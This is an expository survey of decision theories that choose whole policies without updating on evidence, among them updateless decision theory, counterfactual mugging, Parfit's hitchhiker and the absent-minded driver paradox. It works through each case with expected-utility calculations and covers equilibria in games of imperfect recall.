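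In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon grants that the selective theory handles Ahmed's examples but questions whether it still supports two-boxing in every Newcomb problem. Elga lists the theory among those that give up dominance in Newcomb on the Past. One can see why by imagining a predictor who works from the laws and a past state and therefore can't be wrong. Finding $1,000,000 in the opaque box after taking both boxes would break a law. An agent who discards that outcome compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box.

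Sandgren and Williamson also leave open how sure the agent has to be that an outcome would break the laws before the theory discards it. Suppose Suzie is only 99% confident that the past rules out winning $10. If the theory requires certainty, she goes back to Bet 1 and will probably lose. If 99% is enough, a defender of the theory has to explain why 98.99% isn't.

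## Choosing a whole policy before taking account of the evidence

Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about what else to change when they suppose that an agent takes an option, but they agree that she should first update on everything she has observed and then compare her options. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed skipping the update. His proposal soon became known as *updateless decision theory* (UDT). An agent who follows it usually behaves as though she had updated, and philosophers argue about the exceptions.

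### Programs and execution histories

Dai describes an AI that knows its own source code, S. It receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return a string Y. He treats each universe the AI might be in as a computer program, so the AI has a list of programs it cares about, P1, P2 and so on. Some of them run S one or more times, and what they do next depends on what S returns. The full run of a program is its *execution history*, which corresponds to a complete history. E1 is an execution history of P1, E2 of P2, and so on.

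To evaluate an output Y, the AI supposes that S returns Y on input X and works out how every program would then run. This affects programs that run S on X, and programs containing other code logically connected to S, such as code that always returns the first bit of S's output. The AI usually can't deduce all these effects, so Dai gives it a "mathematical intuition" that assigns probabilities to them. He leaves open the problem of how this would work. Functional decision theory, which appeared later, relies on the same kind of logical dependence.

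McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule formally. In slightly simpler notation, it is

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), summed over all vectors E = ⟨E1, E2, …⟩.

M(X, Y, E) is the probability that P1 runs as E1, P2 runs as E2 and so on, if S returns Y on input X. The AI returns the output with the highest total.

The utility function applies to whole vectors because an agent's preferences about one universe may depend on what happens in another. For example, the agent might want a species to survive in at least one universe. If its preferences about each universe don't depend on the others, they reduce to a weight for each program and a utility function for each program's history. The weights then act as a prior, and the rule differs from the policy formula only in evaluating one output instead of a whole policy.

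Dai's AI never conditions on X. A Bayesian agent gives probability zero to every program that conflicts with what it has seen and then rescales the others, but Dai's AI keeps every program on its list. In practice, it can ignore a program that never runs S on X and has no logical connection with what S returns on X. Such a program's history is the same for every Y, so it can't affect which output is best.

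### Bayesian behaviour without updating

Dai uses an urn with five red and five white balls to show how ordinary learning reappears. Someone draws the balls one at a time without putting them back. Before each draw, the AI announces a probability that the ball will be red. Its score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn, so it scores 0 if it was certain and right, and −1 if it said 50%. Its goal is to maximise its total score, averaged over all possible orders of the balls.

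Suppose the first two balls are red. A Bayesian would discard every order that begins differently and note that three of the eight remaining balls are red. Dai's AI discards no orders, but what it returns on the input "red, red" affects its score only in orders that begin with two reds. The next ball is red in three-eighths of those, so the AI returns 3/8, as the Bayesian does, because that gives it the best average score under logarithmic scoring.

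In Dai's sample run, the AI's first five predictions are 0.5, 0.444, 0.375, 0.429 and 0.5, and its total score is −7.98. The total would be the same whatever order the balls came out in, because there are 252 equally likely sequences of colours and the probabilities the AI gives to the colours drawn always multiply to 1/252. The base-2 logarithm of 1/252 is −7.98.

### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov (2009) described a case in which updating does make a difference. Omega, a reliable and honest predictor, tells an agent that it tossed a fair coin, which landed heads, and asks her for $100. Had the coin landed tails, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on heads. She had never heard of this game before the toss, so she had no chance to commit herself, and she will never play it again. Nesov adds that even if reality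 has many branches, the coin landed the same way in almost all of them, so she can't be paying to benefit a counterpart elsewhere.

(Nesov's agent pays on tails. The version here follows Dai, who swaps the sides and gives the agent $100 to begin with. Omega could also use a distant digit of π instead of a coin, which makes it harder to say what the agent knew beforehand.)

| Policy | Money after heads | Money after tails | Expected value |
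|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $100 on heads | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An updateless agent pays, because the policy of paying is better by $4,950 in expectation. With these prizes, paying is the better policy against any predictor who is right more than 50.5% of the time.

An agent who has updated on heads sees that paying would leave it with nothing and refusing would leave it with $100, so it refuses to pay. According to the *Counterfactual mugging* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum on rationality, causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse. Although they disagree about Newcomb's problem, here they both discard the history in which the coin lands tails, and nothing else in the case gives them a reason to pay.

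The urn caused no such conflict because the AI's answer to "red, red" mattered only in histories where it saw two red balls. Here, the agent's action on heads also matters in the tails history, where Omega acts on a prediction of that action. So updating and then picking the best act, which worked for the umbrella, no longer gives the best policy.

### Copies that must act differently

Dai's original rule, which he now calls UDT1, drops updating but still chooses one output at a time. This causes problems when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone copies an agent and labels the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own label and chooses A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters, and nothing otherwise.

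When a UDT1 agent receives input 1, it considers what would follow if S returned A, which depends on what S would then return on input 2. If its mathematical intuition is that S would return A there too, then by symmetry S would also return B on both inputs if it returned B on one, and both options seem worthless. If its intuition is that S would return different outputs on the two inputs, both options seem to earn $10, so it might as well return A. But the other copy reasons in the same way and also returns A, so they get nothing.

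A programmer could make UDT1's copies choose correctly by giving it an intuition that makes copy 1 certain that A succeeds and B fails, and copy 2 certain of the reverse. But the copies would choose correctly only because the programmer had already solved the problem for them.

In version 1.1, the agent sets its input aside and lists every map from inputs to outputs that it could be carrying out. It works out the expected utility of each map f,

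EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

picks the best one, and only then looks up its own input. Here there are four maps. Two of them give both labels the same letter and earn nothing, and the other two earn $10 for each copy. Both copies do the same calculation and break the tie in the same way, so they settle on the same map, such as A for 1 and B for 2. A map of this kind is a policy, so UDT1.1 is the policy formula again with a functional reading of "given".

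Choosing output by output can also leave an agent with a poor result even when there is no tie to break. In an example from LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, someone shows an agent how a coin landed and offers it $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation shows that it would have answered differently had the coin landed the other way. Suppose the agent thinks there is only a 20% chance that it would have said $20 in that other case, and treats this as independent of its present answer. Under UDT1, answering $10 then has an expected value of $8 and answering $20 has an expected value of $4, so the agent takes the $10. Under UDT1.1, the agent compares whole maps from coin results to answers, and says $20 however the coin lands.

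One can treat the agent's different situations as separate players in a game. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* notes that an optimal map is always one. But saying $10 on both sides is also an equilibrium, and an agent that considers one output at a time has no sure way to leave it. Version 1.1 avoids this because all the players share one program and one set of preferences. It doesn't give agents with different preferences a way to agree on a map.

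### Other theories about plans

Philosophers had defended sticking to plans well before Dai. Edward McClennen argued for *resolute choice*, in which an agent adopts the best plan and carries it out even where she would do something else if choosing afresh. David Gauthier made a similar case about assurances and threats. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, describes how a decision can bind someone later through its rational authority over what she does then, without outside force or a mechanism that takes control of her.

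A case from Derek Parfit shows why this might be useful. A woman has broken down in the desert, and the only other driver will rescue her if she promises to pay him a large reward when they reach her home. She can't lie convincingly, so if she were going to keep her money, he would notice and drive on. If she is resolute, she makes the promise, he drives her home, and she pays him.

Updateless choice goes further than sticking to an earlier plan, as the hitchhiker does. The agent who meets Omega never made a plan, but she pays because paying is part of the plan she would have made.

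Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. No single piece changes whether she accepts finitely or infinitely many, so she gains by accepting each one, whatever she does about the others. She therefore accepts them all and ends up with −9. If she could have bound herself to stop after ten pieces, she would have eaten nearly the whole apple and stayed in Eden.

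Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne think this shows only that it is useful to be able to bind oneself. Meacham thinks it counts against the standard theory. Under his alternative, *cohesive decision theory*, an agent acts as she would have bound herself to act if given the chance. She chooses a *comprehensive strategy*, which specifies an act for every decision problem she could face, and judges it by the credences she should have had before she had any evidence. Meacham's formula works with either a causal or an evidential reading of "given". The theory closely resembles UDT1.1, except that it does not involve programs or logical dependence.

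*Policy-based causal decision theory* applies the causal reading to the policy instead of the act. In the Oxford thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett draws a diagram in which an agent's policy causes both her act and the prediction. The agent sets her policy directly, so in Newcomb's problem her one-boxing policy causes the predictor to fill the box. She would also drink the tea in the medical case, since her policy doesn't cause the gene. She reaches the same verdicts as a functional decision theorist without supposing that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't give. Barnett admits that it can be hard to say which influences on a policy are part of it, and if the gene were part of it, the agent would not drink the tea.

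An agent can go wrong by following the best plan if she may not have carried out its earlier steps. In one of Barnett's examples, a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to her. She gets $100 off if she registered last year, but she doesn't know whether she did. The best plan was to register and then join, for a gain of $50. If p is her probability that she registered, joining now is worth 100p − 50 dollars, so she should join only if p is at least 0.5. If she just carried out the remaining step of the best plan, she would join whatever the value of p.

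Barnett avoids this result by letting policies differ only in what they prescribe for the present decision, and by treating last year's registration as beyond the agent's control. Barnett defends this seemingly convenient exception by arguing that if the agent is really uncertain about what she did, her past act can't depend on the policy she is choosing now.

### Evaluating policies and ignoring evidence

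An agent can evaluate whole policies and still update on evidence. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) distinguishes two kinds of evidential agent that make a series of decisions. An *action-evidential* agent treats only its next action as evidence about the hidden state of the world. A *policy-evidential* agent also treats its later actions as evidence, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. Both condition on what has already happened, so both would keep the $100 once they knew the coin had landed heads.

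Policy-evidential and action-evidential agents differ in an example about a parasite that makes people fond of cats. The agent may meet a kitten later, and it can pay a doctor now to test for the parasite and remove it. The policy-evidential agent reflects that it wouldn't pet the kitten, takes this as evidence that it doesn't have the parasite, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent would draw that conclusion only after meeting a kitten, so it sees the doctor. The policy-evidential agent seems to make a worse version of the tea abstainer's mistake, because it is reassured by how it would treat a kitten it may never meet.

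| Theory | What the agent evaluates | What it conditions on |
|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | Its next action | Everything observed so far |
| Policy-evidential | All its actions from now on | Everything observed so far |
| UDT1 | One output for one input | Nothing |
| UDT1.1 | A map from all inputs to outputs | Nothing |
| Cohesive | An act for every decision problem | Nothing |
| Policy-based causal | Its policy for the present decision | Nothing observed since the policy came into being |

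### How early the standpoint has to be

Everitt and colleagues also proved that a causal agent that evaluates its whole future policy behaves exactly like one that evaluates single actions, because intervening on future actions provides no evidence about the past. Barnett's agent behaves differently only because her policy existed before the prediction. So a causal agent that wants the benefits of planning has to evaluate its policy from a time before the prediction.

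Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a contract. Before facing Newcomb's problem, an agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that will cost it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent signs if the predictor hasn't yet made its prediction. The contract makes one-boxing the better act, the predictor foresees this, and the agent leaves with $700,000 instead of $1,000. If the predictor has already made its prediction, signing can't affect what is in the box, so the agent doesn't sign. An evidential agent doesn't need the contract in either case.

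LessWrong considers what the agent in counterfactual mugging would agree to if someone asked her in advance. The answer depends on her decision theory and on when she is asked. A causal decision theorist agrees to pay if she chooses before Omega examines her to predict what she will do. If she chooses after the examination but before the toss, she refuses, although she knows no more about the coin. An evidential decision theorist still agrees at that stage and refuses only after learning that the coin landed heads.

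A causal decision theorist facing the predictor who read her DNA at birth would have to imagine choosing her policy before she existed. If a rational agent should do this, it is hard to know how far back the imagined choice should go. The initial state of a deterministic universe fixes her policy, and few people would claim to choose that state.

Barnett goes back only as far as the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For an AI, this is its original source code, even if someone wrote it on a napkin. For a human, it is some collection of neurons. This rules out the initial state of the universe. It also seems to rule out DNA, which doesn't implement a decision procedure in any obvious sense, so an agent whose predictor read her DNA would presumably take both boxes.

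The same definition makes cooperation between copies depend on their origin. Suppose a professor writes a complete decision algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build an agent from it. The algorithm on the whiteboard is both agents' policy, so each agent's choice of policy affects what the other does, and they cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose the professor only tells the students to use their favourite decision theory, and they happen to write the same algorithm. Neither student's design causes the other, so the agents defect. Dai's agents would cooperate in both cases, because their decision depends on whether the algorithms are logically equivalent.

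Cohesive decision theorists evaluate choices from the standpoint of having less evidence rather than from an earlier time. Barnett agrees with Greene that this is wrong for Newcomb's problem, where the relevant fact is that the prediction came before the act. Meacham also says little about why an ideally rational agent should rely on the credences she would have with no evidence.

### Paying for a history that isn't actual

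The main objection to updateless choice is that the agent in counterfactual mugging gives up $100 for the sake of a history in which the coin landed tails, even though she knows it landed heads. An agent who cares only about what happens to her from now on has even less reason to pay. Bermúdez (2010) raises the related problem that resolute choice looks compelling from one perspective but has to guide action from another. The paying policy is attractive to someone who doesn't know how the coin landed, but the person deciding whether to pay does know.

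Barnett finds no compelling argument for paying Omega in this case, but accepts paying because the same refusal to update helps elsewhere. The chief example is Parfit's hitchhiker. A hitchhiker who follows causal or evidential decision theory would condition on being safe once she was home and keep her money, so a driver who predicted this would leave her in the desert. Barnett's agent doesn't condition on being safe, so she pays and is rescued. But this only partly supports paying Omega. In the actual history, the hitchhiker is alive because she is someone who pays, while the agent who pays Omega has only lost $100, so it would be quite reasonable to pay the driver and refuse Omega.

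One of Nesov's readers argued for paying by considering the other outcome. Suppose the coin had landed tails and Omega told the agent that it would have given her $10,000 if she had been willing to pay on heads. She would certainly wish that she had been that sort of person, and the reader concluded that someone who wants to be that sort of person has to pay when heads comes up. Another reader objected that this treats the two outcomes as still equally likely, when the coin has already landed and she has lost.

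Another comment compared the case to a more familiar one. While you are out, a neighbour spends $100 to buy you one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery, and it loses. Many of us would pay him back, because the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. However, we also want to stay on good terms with our neighbours, and we don't have this reason to pay Omega.

Other cases show that updating can cost an agent money in the actual history. In a symmetrical version of the mugging, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if she would also have paid had it landed the other way. Agents who always pay gain $9,900 every time, and agents who always refuse get nothing. An evidential decision theorist could still pay without caring about unreal histories, if she is confident that she would act the same way however the coin landed. She would be less confident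 of this if Omega asked for $100 on heads and $200 on tails.

Everitt and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Their evidential agents refuse to look, because they would take both boxes after seeing the contents, and the predictor would have foreseen this. An updateless agent can look and still take only the opaque box. It seems odd for a rational agent to avoid free information so that it can protect itself from its own later choice. This is probably better evidence against updating than the mugging is.

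Updatelessness can also make agents vengeful. In LessWrong's example, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her, and he steals something small. Revenge would now only leave her worse off. An updateless Alice takes revenge anyway if people rarely steal from those who carry out their threats, because she then seldom has to follow through. The same reasoning gets the hitchhiker rescued, but here it leads to pointless violence whenever the threat fails.

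Another difficulty is that the best policy depends on which predictors the agent expected to meet. A swindler might keep tossing his coin until it lands heads and only then ask for money. Barnett answers that this would be a different decision problem, in which paying is a bad policy. But the agent still has to assign a probability to the person in front of her being a swindler.

One of Nesov's readers imagined "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose a box contains No-mega with probability p and otherwise contains Omega. Before the agent opens it, a policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950 × (1 − p) dollars to her on average, and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below about 33%. An updateless agent follows this rule even after she sees Omega come out of the box. If p was 40%, she refuses to pay Omega because No-mega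 could have been in the box instead.

Defenders reply that for every imaginable predictor who rewards refusal, there is probably another who rewards payment. These possibilities would roughly cancel out, so Omega's actual offer would determine which policy is best. That is plausible when nothing is known about such predictors, but it is a claim about the prior. If an updateless agent starts with the wrong weights, evidence about which history is actual, including which predictors exist, won't correct them or improve her policy.

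## Carrying out a plan without knowing where one is

The agent who pays Omega carries out a plan that looks bad to her once she knows how the coin landed. A plan can also look bad to someone who has learned nothing since making it. The standard example is the *absent-minded driver*, which Piccione and Rubinstein introduced in their paper on imperfect recall.

A man sits in a bar, planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. He lives off the second exit, and getting home has a utility of 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous part of town, with a utility of 0. If he passes both exits, he can't turn back and has to spend the night in a motel at the end of the highway, with a utility of 1. The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another, so he can't follow the policy "continue at the first exit and turn off at the second".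 He can only choose one probability p of continuing, which applies at each exit he reaches.

He gets home if he continues once and then turns off, which has probability p(1 − p). He ends up at the motel with probability p². The value of his policy is therefore

EU(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing is worth 1 and always turning off is worth 0. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is worth 1.25.

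Randomising rarely helps someone who faces no opponent. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that it can help only if the same situation can come up more than once in a single history. The driver also has to randomise afresh at each exit. If he tossed one coin in the bar and followed the result all night, he would do the same thing at both exits and never get home.

### A reason to abandon the plan

Suppose for now that the driver cannot randomise. His best plan is then to continue, which takes him past both exits and on to the motel. When he finds himself at an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be either one, so turning off is worth 2 on average and continuing is worth 1. He now wants to turn off, although his goals are the same and he always knew that he would reach an exit. But if he is someone who turns off at exits, this must be the first one, so he should continue after all, and the same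 reasoning starts again.

Randomising breaks the circle but leaves a conflict. On the best plan, the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3. Over many nights, three out of every five exits he reaches are first exits, so he should be 0.6 confident that he is at the first exit now. Suppose he reconsiders his whole strategy from this point on, and let q be the probability with which he will continue here and at any later exit. If he is at the first exit, this is worth 4q − 3q², as it was in the bar. If he is at the second, it is worth 4 − 3q. On average, it is worth

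0.6(4q − 3q²) + 0.4(4 − 3q) = 1.6 + 1.2q − 1.8q².

This is highest at q = 1/3, where it equals 1.8. Sticking to 2/3 is worth only 1.6, so he would rather continue with probability 1/3. But a driver who continued with probability 1/3 at every exit would average 1, the same as if he always drove to the motel.

The driver could try to allow for his own change of mind. If he expects to continue with probability 1/3, he will reach the second exit less often, so his credence in being at the first exit rises to 0.75, and the best q becomes 1/2. The only probability he wouldn't want to revise is 4/9, and planning to continue with that probability has an expected payoff of about 1.19.

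Piccione and Rubinstein saw this as a clash between two principles. One is that an agent need not reconsider a good plan unless her information or preferences change. The other is that she should always maximise expected utility given her current beliefs. They thought committing to the best plan was obviously the right rule of behaviour, but had no firm view about how to resolve the paradox.

### Changing only the present act

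Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. In their view, the driver wrongly supposes that he can set his later act from where he is. As Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) summarise the argument in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, the driver at an exit can determine only what he does there. He knows that the same reasoning will apply at the other exit, but he could have coordinated the two acts only while he was still in the bar.

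He should therefore assume that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, and ask what to do at this one:

- Turning off is worth 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, so its expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.
- Continuing at the second exit is worth 1. Continuing at the first exit takes him to the second, where he gets 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, or 2 on average. The expected value of continuing is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

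Both acts have the same value, and so does any mixture of them, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

Turning off and continuing are equally good only because he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. If he expected to continue more often, turning off would be better, and if he expected to continue less often, continuing would be better. So although he may seem to have no reason to follow the plan rather than continue every time, 2/3 is the only probability he can expect of himself and still be content to act on.

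Piccione and Rubinstein had given the same calculation in their original paper, after discussions with Robert Aumann and Roger Myerson, but they treated it as one reasonable assumption among several. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) reaches much the same diagnosis as Aumann and his co-authors by a different argument, and concludes that the driver only appears to be in danger of going back on his plan.

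This resolution doesn't work if the driver can't randomise. If he assumes that he continues at the other exit, he wants to turn off at this one. If he assumes that he turns off at the other exit, this must be the first exit, and he wants to continue. Neither policy is stable, though continuing is clearly the better plan. Wei Dai pointed this out in a LessWrong post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest in this version, and they see no reason why rationality should require a randomising device.

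### What the driver controls

In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein also questioned the claim that the driver controls only his present act. Critics had said that he would need a "mysterious psychic process" to control his act at another exit. Piccione and Rubinstein asked in turn what mysterious process would convince him that a change of mind now is a one-off and gives no evidence about what he will do when he is next in exactly the same circumstances.

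Other game theorists got the best plan from different assumptions. Joseph Halpern suggested that the driver should reconsider only at the first exit he comes to. He would then know where he was, and his calculation would be the same as in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein found this hard to make sense of, because if a driver who wants to change his plan can infer from this that he is at the first exit, it is unclear why a driver who is happy with his plan shouldn't draw inferences from that too.

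Itzhak Gilboa replaced the driver with two agents, either of whom might be called on first. If both use the same probability, the stable probability is again 2/3. The two agents can also settle on an arrangement in which one always turns off and the other always continues. Half the time, the one who continues comes first and the driver gets home, so this arrangement is worth 2. The driver himself can't achieve it, because he can't tell which of the two agents he is.

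The best assumption may depend on what the driver represents. Piccione and Rubinstein take one reading from the mathematician John Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose members share the same interests and act at different times on one simple set of instructions. An employee who disobeys the instructions doesn't change what her colleagues do, so she can naturally treat their acts as fixed. This is much less natural for a single person who expects to repeat the same reasoning in ten minutes.

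Piccione and Rubinstein also described a scenario in which the driver does have some control over his later acts. At each exit, a computer program tells him to continue with probability 2/3. He can type Y to accept this, or N to replace the program with one that automatically continues with some other fixed probability, say 1/3, at this exit and any later one. If he assumes that he would type Y at the other exit, N is worth 1.8 to him and Y is worth 1.6, just as before. It seems he should type N, even though the program was already carrying out the best plan.

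But the option of typing N changes the decision problem. A driver who types N at the first exit isn't asked again at the second, so the new program gives him a crude memory. If r is the probability that he types Y when asked, his policy is worth 1 + r − (2/3)r². The maximum is 1.375, at r = 3/4, which is more than he could get without the new option. If he assumes that he would type Y with probability 3/4 at the other exit, Y and N are each worth 5/3 to him at this one. So the best plan is stable again once it takes into account his power to bind himself.

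### Why the drive seems worth more at an exit

Even if the driver never changes his mind, the value he places on the best plan rises from 4/3 in the bar to 1.6 when he reaches an exit, which is odd because he knew he would reach one. He would accept 4/3 as a fair price for giving up the drive while he was in the bar, but he would refuse it at an exit.

Aumann, Hart and Perry explain a similar shift in *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), using a passenger who makes no driving decisions. The car continues with probability 1/2 at each exit, so at the start it has a 1/4 chance of reaching the end of the highway. At an exit, the passenger is two-thirds confident that it is the first one, and his probability of reaching the end is 1/3. A $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car reaches the end therefore has an expected loss of $5 at the start, but an expected gain of $3.33 at an exit.

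Both valuations are correct. A passenger whose policy is to buy a ticket at every exit loses $30 on half of his trips and $60 on a quarter of them. On the remaining quarter, he reaches the end with two winning tickets and gains $140, so he makes $5 per trip on average. Trips that reach the end involve more purchases, which is why tickets are worth buying at exits but not at the start.

The driver's two figures differ for the same reason. Under the best plan, the drive is worth 4/3 at the first exit and 2 at the second. The average over all the exits he reaches is 1.6, but the average over nights is 4/3. He can use either figure, as long as he doesn't choose a policy as if he received a separate payoff at each exit.

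### Two rules for belief

The same kind of calculation applies to any situation that may recur within a history. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) sets out two general rules for what an agent should believe in such a situation. Piccione and Rubinstein had introduced both rules as "consistency" and "Z-consistency".

Under *generalised thirding*, the agent's credence in each possible location is proportional to how often it expects to be there under its policy:

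credence in a location = P(reaching that location | π) ÷ expected number of times the situation occurs under π.

This rule gives the driver's 0.6, because he expects to reach 1 + 2/3 = 5/3 exits per night, and 1 ÷ 5/3 = 0.6. It also gives the thirder's answer for Sleeping Beauty, assigning each of her possible awakenings a probability of 1/2 ÷ 1.5 = 1/3.

Under *generalised double halving*, the agent's credence in each history is proportional to its prior probability if it contains the present situation at all, however often it does:

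credence in a history = P(history | π) ÷ P(the situation occurs at least once | π).

Histories that don't contain the situation get zero. The name includes "double" because halfers who use this rule answer 1/2 both when Beauty wakes and when she learns that it is Monday.

On the best plan, the driver's credences are as follows.

| History | In the bar | At an exit, by generalised thirding | At an exit, by generalised double halving |
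|---|---|---|---|
| Turns off at the first exit | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Gets home | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Reaches the motel | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Generalised double halving changes nothing here because every history contains at least one exit. Generalised thirding gives twice as much weight to histories with two exits.

### Matching beliefs to a decision theory

Each rule makes the best plan stable when combined with the right decision theory. In this setting, a causal decision theorist treats her acts at other locations as fixed. An evidential decision theorist assumes that whatever she does now, she also does whenever she is in the same situation.

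EDT works with generalised double halving because a driver who considers continuing with probability q assumes that he does so at both exits, and gives each history the probability it would have under that policy. He therefore maximises 4q − 3q² again and chooses q = 2/3. If he can't randomise, it still works, because he compares 1 for continuing with 0 for turning off. More generally, what an agent does in a situation can't affect whether the situation arises a first time. Histories without the situation therefore contribute the same amount whatever she chooses, and she can leave them out of the calculation.

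The reason CDT works with generalised thirding is less obvious. Suppose the driver raises p very slightly at both exits. The value of his policy changes by approximately the sum of two effects, each calculated by holding the other act fixed. He reaches the first exit with probability 1, and continuing there is better than turning off by 4 − 3p. He reaches the second exit with probability p, and continuing there is worse by 3. Weighting these differences by the probabilities of reaching the exits gives a sum of 4 − 3p − 3p = 4 − 6p, the slope of 4p − 3p². A causal decision theorist who uses generalised thirding weights the two exits in the same proportions, 1 to p. She is therefore indifferent between her acts exactly where the slope is zero, which here is the best plan.

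The other two pairings don't support the best plan. If a causal driver uses double halving and divides his credence in each history equally between its exits, he is two-thirds confident of being at the first exit. Continuing is then worth 5/3 and turning off 4/3, so he prefers to continue. If an evidential driver uses generalised thirding, he maximises (8q − 6q²)/(1 + q) and chooses q ≈ 0.53. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that this calculation counts histories with two exits twice, although the driver gets only one payoff in them.

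| What the driver thinks he is choosing | Rule for belief | Stable probability of continuing | Value as a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| This act only (CDT) | Generalised thirding | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Both acts (EDT) | Generalised double halving | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| This act only (CDT) | Generalised double halving | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| Both acts (EDT) | Generalised thirding | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| This act and any later one | Generalised thirding | 4/9 | 1.19 |

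The last row is Piccione and Rubinstein's original calculation, in which the driver assumes that changing his mind affects what he does at a later exit but not at an earlier one. His reasoning therefore fits neither decision theory as defined here.

As with Sleeping Beauty, the choices alone don't show which rule for belief is right. Neither do Dutch book arguments, which are meant to refute one of the rules with a series of losing bets.

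### Stable plans that are bad plans

Tewolde and colleagues call a policy an *equilibrium* if an agent who follows it never finds herself in a situation where she would prefer to act differently. Whether a policy is one depends on how the agent forms beliefs and compares acts, so there is one kind of equilibrium for each pairing. In any finite decision problem where the agent can randomise,

1. every ex ante optimal policy is an equilibrium for EDT with generalised double halving, and
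2. every equilibrium for EDT with generalised double halving is also an equilibrium for CDT with generalised thirding.

If an evidential decision theorist could do better by changing what she does whenever she is in some situation, the changed plan would be better, so the original plan wasn't optimal. And if no change to what she does in a situation improves her plan, no very small change does either, which is what the causal test requires.

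Neither statement holds in reverse. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent who chooses left or right twice and has forgotten her first choice by the second. She gets 1 if she goes left both times, 2 if she goes right both times, and 0 otherwise. Always going right is best, but always going left is also an equilibrium for both theories, just as saying $10 was for the agent who was offered $10 or $20. Always going left would still be an equilibrium if she got a million for going right twice.

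A causal decision theorist can also keep to a bad plan when she cannot tell her decisions apart. In a longer version of the driver's problem, there are three exits and only the third has any value, a utility of 6. If the driver always turns off, he must be at the first exit, and continuing would only take him to the second, where he would turn off for nothing. A causal decision theorist therefore has no reason to change this plan, although continuing with probability 2/3 at each exit would have an expected utility of 0.89. An evidential decision theorist does change it, because she assumes that if she continues now, she will also be more likely to continue later. When an agent faces only one kind of situation, as in both versions of the problem, her evidential equilibria are always optimal plans.

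In another example, an agent can be stuck with a plan that is only moderately bad. Piccione and Rubinstein devised the example, which Halpern and Pass (2022) call the match-nature game in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*. An agent sees how a fair coin landed and can stop and receive 2. If she continues, she forgets the result and has to guess it. After heads, a right guess is worth 3 and a wrong one −6. After tails, a right guess is worth 4 and a wrong one −2.

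The best plan is to stop on heads, continue on tails and guess tails, which is worth 3 on average. An agent who sees heads would get 3 instead of 2 if she continued and guessed heads, but she would have to remember the switch. By the time she guesses, she will have forgotten how the coin landed, and if she still follows the original plan she will guess tails and get −6. If she treats her later guess as fixed, she stops. The opposite plan, to continue only on heads and guess heads, is stable for the same reason but is worth only 2.5 on average.

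An agent can avoid bad equilibria by finding the best plan and following it, as an agent using UDT1.1 would. Dai recommends this for the driver, who only has to remember the answer he found in the bar or work it out again at each exit. In Dai's version, the agent receives a random string at each exit and turns off for a third of the possible strings. It never needs to assign a probability to being at the first exit. One commenter saw this as a weakness because, although the method gives the right act, the driver surely ought to have a belief about where he is.

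Working out the plan again is also risky if plans tie for best. Halpern and Pass change the match-nature game so that guesses after tails have the same payoffs as guesses after heads. Two plans then tie for best, each worth 2.5, and an agent who has forgotten which one she adopted doesn't know what to guess. They suggest that a prudent agent might stop whichever way the coin lands, and get 2. Breaking ties by a fixed rule, as copies using UDT1.1 do, would solve this.

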